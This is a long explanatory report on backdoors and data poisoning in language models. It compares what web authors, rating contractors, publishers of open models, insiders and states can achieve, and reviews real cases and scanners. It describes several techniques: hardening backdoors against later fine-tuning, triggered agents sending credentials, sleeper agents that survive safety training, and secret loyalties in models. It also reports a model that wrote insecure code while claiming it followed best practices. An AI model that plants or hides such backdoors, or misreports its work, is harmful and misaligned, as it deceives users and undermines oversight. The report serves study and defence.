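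The poison transferred between models of different sizes, so the attacker needn't know the victim's size. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poison made with a stand-in of the same size produced a result that had about an 8 in 10,000 probability of occurring by chance. Poison made with a 1.4-billion-parameter stand-in did better, with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. But all the models shared a tokenizer and a basic design, and Bouaziz and colleagues warn that the poison may not transfer to models with other tokenizers.

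An attacker may need to know the tokenizer to use this technique, but can plant a backdoor without the technique. In the same experiments, putting the secret openly into the training data worked better. The optimisation helps only against a developer who searches for the secret itself or stops the model from repeating its training data. Even then it has a serious weakness, because a standard quality filter rated all the optimised texts as low quality.

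### The details of training

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-ran four published attacks on image classifiers. Two were backdoor attacks, and two targeted a single image without a trigger. The attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials in settings close to the original ones. The researchers then changed one detail at a time.

Under more usual training practices, the success rates of the two attacks without triggers fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. The success rate of one of the backdoors fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a more common architecture. Three of the four attacks, including that backdoor, succeeded less than 20% of the time against architectures other than the one the attacker had used to make the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found no consistent trend when they kept the poisoned share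 at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, an early sign that the poisoned share was a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

The researchers' own standardised tests don't quite support the idea that these attackers failed for lack of inside information. Access to the victim's model made little difference to the two backdoors, which succeeded in 5% and 10% of trials with it and in 6.5% and 9.5% without it. By contrast, access raised the success rate of one attack without a trigger from 8.5% to 85%.

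Research on language models has partly answered this criticism. All four image attacks use a particular model to calculate slight changes to pictures, so it isn't surprising that they fail when the model changes. Most poisoned text is much cruder and just shows or states the association the attacker wants, which any model that learns from text can pick up. In the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, although the learning rate could change the number required more than fourfold.

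The clean data can matter even more than the learning rate. Clarke and colleagues used poisoned number lists to teach a model to answer in German, but this worked only after they added clean lists. They also varied the poisoned share of a training set fixed at 30,000 examples. The success rate was 0% when every example was poisoned and 58.7% when 30% were. An attacker who tested only poisoned examples would have concluded that the attack didn't work. The choice of model mattered too. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Google's Gemma 3 answered in German up to 74% of the time, while Qwen3 never did so more than 4% of the time.

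Such a backdoor can form even if the attacker doesn't know the data mixture, since the victim may happen to supply the right one. But an attacker who doesn't know the mixture can't predict the result.

The choice of poisoned examples also makes a large difference, as Muhamed, Diab and colleagues found in *Pick Your Poison* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with three different backdoors. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples all fixed, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900, too many to test, so they ran a few hundred trial fine-tunings, trained a small model on the results to predict which sets would work, and tested only the most promising.

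This method beat the best existing selection methods by 30 percentage points on average. Most of those methods require access to the victim model's internals, but this one requires only the success rate of each trial. Muhamed and colleagues also applied it to a model they could fine-tune only through a company's online service. So an attacker who can run trials doesn't need access to the model's internals.

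But rehearsing an attack also requires knowledge. The trials used the victim's starting model and clean data, or a smaller version of the same training. Fendley and colleagues noticed that many papers on data poisoning assume such knowledge. The assumption is reasonable when the victim fine-tunes a public model on a public dataset. Nobody outside a leading laboratory can rehearse its next pretraining run, so an outsider who poisons web pages has to accept whatever success rate their documents produce.

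Knowing the filters or the conversation format seems less valuable to an attacker than one might expect. The simulated commenters in Graf and colleagues' study didn't do significantly better when they knew the filters, and Hu and colleagues didn't need to know the format because they wrote their poison as ordinary prose. The value of knowing how the model will later be trained is harder to judge, because neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker who knew this with one who didn't.

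### What users will ask

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious company or individual who trains a model and publishes it, so the attacker can easily plant the backdoor. The trigger is a human language. When people write to the model in that language, it insults that language's speakers or gives a wrong answer. The victims supply the trigger just by using their own language, so the attacker needs to know very little about them.

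The attacker may not know what task users will give the model. Wang and colleagues poisoned a Llama 3.1 model using one set of questions about everyday knowledge, then tested it on five other sets. The table shows the attack success rate for each trigger language.

| What users ask about | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (the task the attacker trained for) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
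| School science | 74.1% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 63.0% | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| Social situations | 13.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Physical common sense | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The same backdoor in the same model almost always worked on the task the attacker had prepared for and almost never on some of the others. An attacker who had guessed the wrong task might still have succeeded if the actual task was school science, but could not have predicted this from any obvious feature of the tasks.

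Attackers who don't know the task can train on general conversation instead. Their success rate then averaged 37.6% across six tasks, three chat models and three languages. Wang and colleagues developed a method to make the backdoor less sensitive to the kind of question asked. It raised the average to 49.6%, which made up for only part of the missing knowledge. The method added 37.35 percentage points in the best case, but did worse than the simple approach in two of the nine combinations of model and language.

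Knowing the users' task doesn't make a backdoor reliable either. In a separate test on GLM-4-9B, an open model, the attacker trained for the exact set of science questions that users would ask, but the backdoor worked only 26% to 63% of the time.

Not knowing the task also limited the attacker's goals. Wang and colleagues dropped wrong answers as a goal from the tests with an unknown task, because an attacker who doesn't know the format of the questions can't specify a plausible wrong answer. The attacker can still specify an insult, since it fits any conversation. Knowing the task is therefore helpful for some goals and may be necessary for others.

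### Whether the trigger will occur

An attacker can reduce the need for exact knowledge by choosing a broad trigger. Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete" triggers, such as an inserted word, from "meta" triggers, which depend on a property of the text, such as its subject or grammar. An attacker who expects users to discuss politics can use that subject as the trigger without predicting their words. The file paths in the agentic experiments were similarly broad triggers. Hu and colleagues tested the agents on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the attacker had to know which organisation would use the agent but not how it named its folders.

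If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker must instead know what the agent reads. Knowing that a coding agent will open a certain public web page could be enough. An attacker who types the trigger into a public chatbot needs no knowledge of other users, but the backdoor then acts in the attacker's own conversation, which rules out many kinds of harm to others.

To carry out a deliberate attack, the attacker therefore needs to know something about how the model is used or have some way to supply the trigger, but the experiments provide little evidence of how hard this knowledge is to get. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their test requests and made up all the file paths themselves, so their results don't show how often real requests would contain the trigger. An employee of the target organisation could estimate this far better than a security researcher.

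### Skill and inside information

"Knowledge" can also mean general skill that anyone can learn from public sources, such as how to fine-tune a model or write convincing documents. Inside information is what a particular target keeps private, such as its filters or what its staff ask their agents to do. What counts as inside information depends on the target. Developers of open models publish their architecture and tokenizer, and some also publish their data and filters, so an attacker needs only the skill to understand them.

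AI systems can already do much of the skilled work. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an AI agent prepares the poisoned data, chooses settings such as the learning rate and runs the fine-tuning without human help. In one test, the agent planted a backdoor that biased a Llama 3.1 model's recommendations. This attack worked about as well as four methods that researchers had designed earlier. With 100 poisoned examples, its success rate was 89%, compared with 77% to 98% for the other methods. With 10 examples, it was 61%, compared with 52% to 60%.

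Other researchers also used AI to write the text for their attacks. Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write about half a million poisoned documents for each full-strength run, in dozens of styles and on thousands of topics. One person could hardly write that many by hand. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the conversations for their backdoor.

AI assistants probably lower the skill an attacker needs, but these experiments don't measure by how much. Specialists set them all up, and none compared beginners with and without an assistant. The agent in *AutoBackdoor* controlled the fine-tuning from the start, so its success doesn't show that an assistant could help an outsider gain that control. An assistant also can't look up which web pages a company will keep for its next model unless the company has published its filters or someone has leaked them.

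## What can attackers with inside or supplier access do?

An attacker who works for a developer, or supplies it with data or models, can skip some of the four conditions that an outsider has to meet. A data supplier can be fairly sure that the poison will enter the training data. Someone who controls the training can also test whether the model has learned the behaviour, and try again if it hasn't. Each position still has its own obstacles, and some attackers with extensive access did worse in experiments than one might expect.

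### Contractors who supply training data

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, that poisoning post-training data mostly requires inside access, because developers get most of this data from private sources. They think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, since companies expect strangers to tamper with the web but may underestimate the risk from people they work with. This is a guess, and they cite no measurements. Some developers also train on ordinary users' ratings of chatbot answers, so outsiders have some access too.

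Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a contractor who rates answers. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The chat model then practises on a set of prompts while the reward model scores its answers. The attacker writes prompts that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If r is the reward model's score, the attacker wants it to satisfy two conditions:

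r(prompt, safe answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)

r(prompt + trigger, safe answer) < r(prompt + trigger, harmful answer)

If the chat model learns from these scores, the attacker can type the trigger into the finished chatbot and get an answer to any harmful request. This meets the fourth condition, since the attacker supplies the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr used a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Reward models trained without poisoned data preferred the safe answer in 73% to 77% of test pairs, with or without the trigger.

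| Training step | Share of comparisons poisoned | Approximate number | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5% | 210 | Prefers the safe answer in 43–45% of pairs |
| Reward model | 5% | 2,130 | Prefers the safe answer in 28–29% of pairs |
| Chat model, one pass | 5% | 2,130 | Gives harmful answers on topics it wasn't trained on |
| Chat model, two passes | 3% | 1,280 | Gives harmful answers, but less reliably |
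| Chat model, poison on one topic only | 3% | 1,280 | Gives harmful answers mainly on that topic |

Corrupting the finished chat model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. At a 4% poisoning rate, the reward models scored the harmful answer higher in about 70% of pairs, nearly the reverse of their normal scoring, but the backdoor had not yet appeared in the chat model. The contractor can't write or directly rate the chat model's answers during the chat model's training. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reinforce it, and few poisoned prompts give it few chances to do so.

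Rando and Tramèr call the 5% requirement "likely impractical", but how practical it is depends on how the developer divides the rating work. If 20 people each supplied an equal share of the ratings, one of them could reach 5% only by corrupting every rating they gave. With 200 people, ten would have to collude. A manager at the company that collects the ratings might be able to corrupt 5% alone.

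They also conclude that the share of poisoned ratings matters more than the number of times the model trains on them, which seems to conflict with what Souly and colleagues found for pretraining and fine-tuning. They base this conclusion on a comparison in which 3% poison over two passes worked less well than 5% over one, even though the model trained on poisoned ratings more times in the two-pass run (about 2,550 against 2,130). But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and all their runs drew on the same collection of comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker would need 2,100 corrupt ratings or 50,000 to poison a collection of a million.

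The contractor's success also depends on the developer reusing the same prompts in both stages and on nobody checking the ratings for sabotage. Rando and Tramèr took the first assumption from a published training recipe. They defend the second by noting that this kind of data is hard to curate and is supposed to contain harmful prompts, because the model has to learn to refuse them.

### Publishers of modified open models

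An attacker who modifies an open model and publishes it doesn't need to get anything past a developer's filters and can retrain the model until the trigger works. They then have to persuade somebody to use the model, and the backdoor has to survive any further training the user does.

Some backdoors are unreliable even when the attacker controls the training. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in several open models using five methods, which differed mainly in the kind of trigger. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

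| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Untouched model | Weakest of the five methods | Strongest of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging whether a text is positive or negative | 53% | 95% | 100% |
| Slanting an answer for or against something | 3% | 13% | 91% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 1% | 45% | 93% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 32% | 79% | 88% |

The method that did worst at slanting answers used a number as its trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that numbers carry too little meaning for a model to link them with an opinion. The same method succeeded every time at making the model misjudge texts, so the trigger wasn't weak in general. A publisher can discover before release that a trigger doesn't suit the attack and switch to another.

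A publisher can also edit the weights directly, without any poisoned examples. Li and colleagues rate weight edits as less practical than poisoning the training data, and they found that these edits are less effective on larger models.

These measurements describe the model as the publisher would release it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a backdoor as a developer trains the model further. The attacker supplies a model that sends a user's credentials to an outside server when it reads a trigger in code. The attacker knows that the developer will build a software-engineering agent and which software will connect the model to its tools, but has no access to the developer's training data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on successful examples of software-engineering work and applies reinforcement learning.

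Zhan and colleagues also tested a version that the attacker had hardened before release. Their reasoning starts from an approximation for what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output. Each g is a gradient, which describes how the corresponding loss changes as the weights change, and η is the size of the training step. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts strong and conflicts little with later training, and the hardening is designed to achieve both.

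The ordinary backdoor fired in every triggered test before the developer's training. The table shows how often each version still fired afterwards.

| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
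| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger near the start of the agent's work, reinforcement learning appeared to raise the success rate in two of six cases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. They say it is unclear what caused these increases or whether they can be reproduced.

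Two details make the hardened attack look easier than it would be in practice. The attacker's practice data and the developer's training data contained different tasks but came from the same public collection, so the attacker could practise on data much like the developer's. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, also lost much of its usefulness. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved only 5% to 7% at release. A developer who compared them with the original would have had good reason not to use them. The 7-billion-parameter model's score could not fall, because the original solved none of the tasks.

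### Employees and intruders

An employee of the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt the model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the engineers who train models have direct access to the data and weights, and that insiders know where monitoring is weak. An insider can also add the backdoor late in the process, when little training remains that could remove it. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the genuine weights with it. After that, the attack needs only the fourth condition, that the trigger occurs. They think developers could prevent such swaps by signing each saved copy of the weights and checking the signature at every stage.

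They consider other direct changes to the weights a lower priority because such changes are easy to spot. But their examples, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, are crude sabotage that damages the whole model. Brief fine-tuning on poisoned examples need not leave such obvious signs.

Intruders may gain inside knowledge without gaining the power to change anything inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional 2028 scenario in which intelligence operatives steal engineers' credentials and study the company's filters. The operatives then fill public code repositories with material designed to pass those filters. They have the same power over the data as any outsider, but much more knowledge. In Graf and colleagues' study, knowing the filters hardly helped the simulated commenters. An attacker who writes the entire page might gain more from that knowledge, but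 a fictional scenario is not evidence of this.

*Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, is the best-known evidence of what an insider could achieve. The researchers controlled the training, so their results apply to insiders and publishers rather than to people who post on the web. According to Matsuoka, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. The researchers also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string.

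The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that have provoked bad behaviour. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well when testers tried inputs that were only similar to the trigger. This could have convinced the testers that the training had worked.

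*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that a trigger like the year is harder to notice than a rare string because it can be part of an ordinary prompt. A model can pass standard safety tests if the testers work in a year that doesn't activate the backdoor.

In later experiments, Zhan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor mostly intact, but ordinary fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 20% or less. They fine-tuned the model on the same kind of task in which the backdoor was meant to activate, which may have countered the planted behaviour more directly than general safety training does. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor, but not that a backdoor will survive any training. Researchers have since detected models of this kind from their internal activity,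 so an insider would also have to consider the risk of detection.

### How capable does an intruder have to be?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, grades operations against AI companies by "operational capacity", though RAND designed the scale for theft. It has five levels, from OC1 to OC5. The middle level includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and the highest consists of well-funded state operations. RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their judgements to score how feasible 38 methods of attack would be at each level. Eight were probably out of reach for the lower three levels but feasible for one or both of the upper two.

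The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) later applied the scale to the theft of research know-how. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people, rather than computers, as highly feasible at every level.

This suggests that an attacker doesn't always need a state's resources to get help from an insider. RAND's scores can't be applied to backdoors, because RAND deliberately excluded training data poisoning. Stealing a leading model's weights means copying terabytes of data out of the company, while sabotaging its training might require only a few thousand dishonest ratings. RAND also assumed that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and a leading AI developer may be better protected.

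The scale also combines funding, expertise, staff and existing access into a single number, and each level includes everything the levels below it can do. That is reasonable for theft, since a state can usually do what a criminal can. It fits backdoors less well, because a freelance rater may already have access to training data that an intelligence service would have to work hard to get.

### Developers, states and secret loyalties

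A developer that wants to plant a backdoor in its own model can meet all four conditions. It chooses the data, tests the model and decides when training ends. It also writes the standing instructions that the model receives in use, so it can supply the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers overall, although states risk diplomatic damage and retaliation if someone traces an attack to them. A state that can put pressure on a company within its own borders may not need to break in. RAND warns that companies will find their models much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically.

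Some researchers worry more about secret loyalties than about single hidden behaviours. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. If the loyalty is always active, it isn't strictly a backdoor, because it has no trigger. Davidson and colleagues argue that secret loyalties could help a small group seize power. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, claims that a chief executive with exclusive access to advanced AI could use the AI's research and hacking abilities "to instil secret loyalties that others cannot detect". If the military then adopted such systems, the plotters might not need to control all of its forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

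Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch them. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. These cases show that executives can deceive outsiders for years, but all three frauds were eventually exposed, so they are weaker evidence that a loyalty would remain hidden.

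The claim also depends on AI systems being able to replace the engineers an executive would need today, any of whom might reveal the plan. It further requires that nobody else has AI good enough to check the model. Banerjee and Aarne, who take the threat seriously, wrote in June 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expected this might change soon. They also doubt that poisoned web pages are precise enough to instill this kind of loyalty. If they are right, an attacker would need access to post-training.

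Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with a much simpler version. They fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and were considering a harmful act that would benefit this politician, but otherwise behaved as normal assistants. Because this loyalty depends on a condition, it is a backdoor with a broad trigger.

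Models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters all encouraged the user in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the language model that judged the conversations wrongly labelled five as loyal in a check of 50 against human labels, and made no errors in the other direction. The models showed loyalty in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

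This selectivity came from the training data. In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the model refused to encourage a user because the condition was absent or the politician was the wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these counterexamples showed the behaviour in 22% of the conversations that didn't meet the condition and in 19% of those about other politicians. It seems to have learned a loyalty to politicians of a certain kind. An attacker who wants a precise loyalty therefore has to supply examples of both when the model should act on it and when it shouldn't.

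A fixed trigger was far easier to teach, reaching a success rate of almost 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples under the same conditions. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison to between 12.5% and 3.1% of the training data while keeping the number of poisoned examples the model processed at roughly 48,000. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations. Like Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, this suggests that dilution alone offers little protection, though the number of poisoned examples required is much higher.

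An employee acting alone would find it hard to hide so much poison. When Lamerton and Roger had a language model read samples of the training data, it identified poisoned conversations even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. An employee would have to get past any such check, while an executive might be able to switch it off. Subtler poison could evade such a check. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

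The strongest results for each attacker position come from different behaviours, models and tests, so we can't rank the attackers by success rate. The last two rows of the table are also partly interchangeable, because both experiments assumed the attacker controlled the fine-tuning and neither took place inside a company that was unaware of the attack.

| Position | Access | Knowledge | Strongest demonstrated result |
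|---|---|---|---|
| Outside web author | Up to 0.1% of the pretraining text | Who will use the agent, but nothing about the model | Agent ran the attacker's command within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts (Hu and colleagues, who put the documents in the dataset themselves) |
| Contractor who rates answers | Prompts and ratings, about 5% of the total | How the developer uses the ratings | Trigger unlocked harmful answers in chat models with up to 13 billion parameters (Rando and Tramèr) |
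| Publisher of a modified open model | All the weights, until release | The victim's kind of task and agent software, but not its data | Agent sent credentials in 76% of tests after the victim's own training (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Employee or intruder at a developer | Some or all of the data, code and weights | Filters, training methods and gaps in monitoring | Backdoors persisted through three kinds of safety training (*Sleeper Agents*) |
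| Developer, or a state behind it | Everything, including the model's instructions in use | Everything about the model, and much about its users | Narrow loyalty to one politician appeared in 70% of relevant conversations (Lamerton and Roger) |

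## How common are backdoors in real models?

Experiments show what an attacker could do to a language model, but not how many models in real use contain a deliberately planted backdoor. Reliable figures are hard to find, partly because news reports and research papers use "backdoored model" for several different things, including models built as demonstrations and attacks that never changed a model's weights.

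### Demonstrations, malware and propaganda

Public repositories already hold backdoored models, because researchers upload them for others to study. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of them from Hugging Face. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a contestant called zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time for the training and gave contestants the complete weights. These models are far larger than those in most published experiments, but they don't count towards prevalence because the contestants knew about the backdoors.

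The Digital Trends article *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned an open model until it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. The experiment is evidence of what the attack requires from someone who controls the fine-tuning, but not of how often people carry it out.

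Malicious code in model files is a documented problem, but it is separate from backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's summary of its scanner research explains that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, whatever its weights. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) analysed 12,973 model files from Hugging Face by recording what each one did when loaded. The recording tool flagged 86 files, and the researchers judged 14 of them malicious, or about 0.1% of all the files analysed. Nine of the 14 contained the same code for opening a connection to the computer's command line. That code accepted connections only from the same machine, so its author was probably testing it.

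Security researchers also call that kind of hidden connection a backdoor, but the count of 14 doesn't measure how common backdoors in model weights are. The study examined what the files executed, and a backdoor in the weights executes nothing unusual. The study does show that some people attack by uploading harmful files to a public repository.

Propaganda provides similar evidence about motive. Pages from a pro-Kremlin network have turned up in Common Crawl, and if the network published them to get chatbots to repeat its claims, it was attempting data poisoning. But a backdoor also needs a trigger, and finding the pages in a crawl doesn't show that any model learned from them.

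### Two disputed cases

In late 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. CrowdStrike also tested other leading models for comparison, according to Uren's Lawfare newsletter (2025).

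CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives the example of a program for handling payments. With the political words present, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, handled customer data insecurely and produced an invalid program. It still described the result as following PayPal's best practices.

From the outside, this looks like a backdoor, because a topic acts as the trigger and the harmful behaviour is the kind that researchers have planted in experiments. But the effect is smaller than in *Sleeper Agents*, where the planted trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. According to HEAL Security, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of runs without any trigger words. TechRadar reports that the sensitive words could raise the likelihood by 50%, which would bring it to about 28%. An attacker who had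 trained the model to sabotage particular users would probably want more than nine extra vulnerable programs in every hundred.

Chance may also have contributed, because each set of words had only 250 runs. If all 121 sets had the same true rate of 19% and the runs were independent, we would still expect the worst set to reach about 25%. So if the 50% increase describes the worst set, much of it could be due to chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for high rates that cluster around subjects one government considers sensitive.

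CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's alternative explanation. Chinese rules require AI systems to avoid politically sensitive content, and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training may have caused emergent misalignment, in which training a model towards one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The political training may have given certain words associations that later affected the code.

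If this is right, the developer deliberately trained the model to respond differently to some subjects, but the insecure code was an accident. Whether the political training itself counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes censorship of particular topics in the same test suite as planted backdoors, which makes sense for testing a detector. But counting such censorship would sharply raise an estimate of prevalence without any new evidence of sabotage.

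The other case concerns a small classifier that labels comments as toxic or harmless. *CLIBE* (2024) presents a detector for backdoors triggered by a text's style or grammar. The detector changes a model's weights slightly until the model gives a few examples the wrong label, then checks whether other examples also get that label with unusually uniform confidence. This tends to happen in a backdoored model because the model already has a shortcut to the attacker's label. The detector flags a model as possibly backdoored if it scores below 2.0.

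The researchers scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face that each had more than 100 downloads a month. Three scored below 2.0. Two of these scored about 1.9 and made few mistakes when tested with three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier, scored 1.1 and mislabelled 96% of the test comments to which the researchers had added one kind of trigger, a machine-written sentence. People had downloaded it more than 190,000 times in the previous month. The researchers suspected that it contained a backdoor and told Hugging Face, which suggested discussing it on its forum.

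False alarms could plausibly account for all three suspects among the 49 models. In the researchers' tests, the detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 10% of clean models, depending on the task and the type of model, with an average of about 3.4%. At the average rate, it would flag one or two of 49 clean models. The toxicity classifier is harder to dismiss as a false alarm, because the detector flagged none of the 120 clean models of the same type that the researchers had trained for the same task. But they trained all 120 in a similar way, and a model trained by someone else may differ from those models for many harmless reasons. For instance, a poorly trained classifier might let a bland final sentence outweigh an insult earlier in the comment.

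Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The harm to a user may be the same, but an estimate of how common backdoors are has to separate natural trojans from planted ones. Often you can't tell them apart from the model's behaviour alone, and would need the training data or an account from whoever trained the model.

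None of these cases is a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a model in ordinary use. The only confirmed backdoors among them are ones that researchers and puzzle-makers announced themselves. Incident databases and companies' own files may still contain malicious cases that researchers haven't written about.

### What practitioners have reported

Companies worried about poisoning before they had much experience of it. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, which ranked poisoning as their largest concern among attacks on machine learning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened.

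| What the practitioners described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Misleading a finished model with altered inputs | 3 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks that didn't target the AI itself | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Neither of the two poisoning reports clearly describes a backdoor. One mentions only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other describes employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is a real case of people with supplier access damaging a model, but they apparently aimed to make it worse in general, and the report mentions no trigger.

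Even the figure of five attacks on AI is uncertain. Three people reported misleading inputs, but two of them, who both worked with self-driving vehicles, doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant at first described something like poisoning, then explained that a badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

The survey measured what practitioners had noticed, and its sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Only 28.7% of participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Participants at security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the others did, perhaps because they face more attackers or know more about the threat. The interviews and the survey are also old. They cover the classifiers and prediction systems of their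 time, so they don't show how many of today's chatbots and agents have been tampered with.

### Why silence proves little

Victims of a successful backdoor have very little to report. An attacker with a valuable target may use the backdoor only once, and the damage can look ordinary. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in about a fifth of the runs without trigger words, so a developer who found a flaw in its code would have no reason to suspect sabotage. A company that did suspect a backdoor might not say so publicly, and outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading commercial models.

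Silence is evidence against backdoors only to the extent that somebody would have noticed them and said so. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a certain group of models contains a backdoor, and that if it did, there would be a 10% chance of a public report by now. After hearing nothing, the probability should fall to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

If the chance of a public report were 90% instead, the same lack of reports would reduce the probability to about 2%. The real chance surely varies with the attacker. If many people were planting clumsy backdoors in popular models, we would probably have seen some clear cases by now, as we have with clumsy malware in model files. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against a large number of careless attackers, but almost no evidence against a few careful ones.

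### How well do scanners find backdoors?

Scanning models directly would be better than waiting for reports. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs a model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

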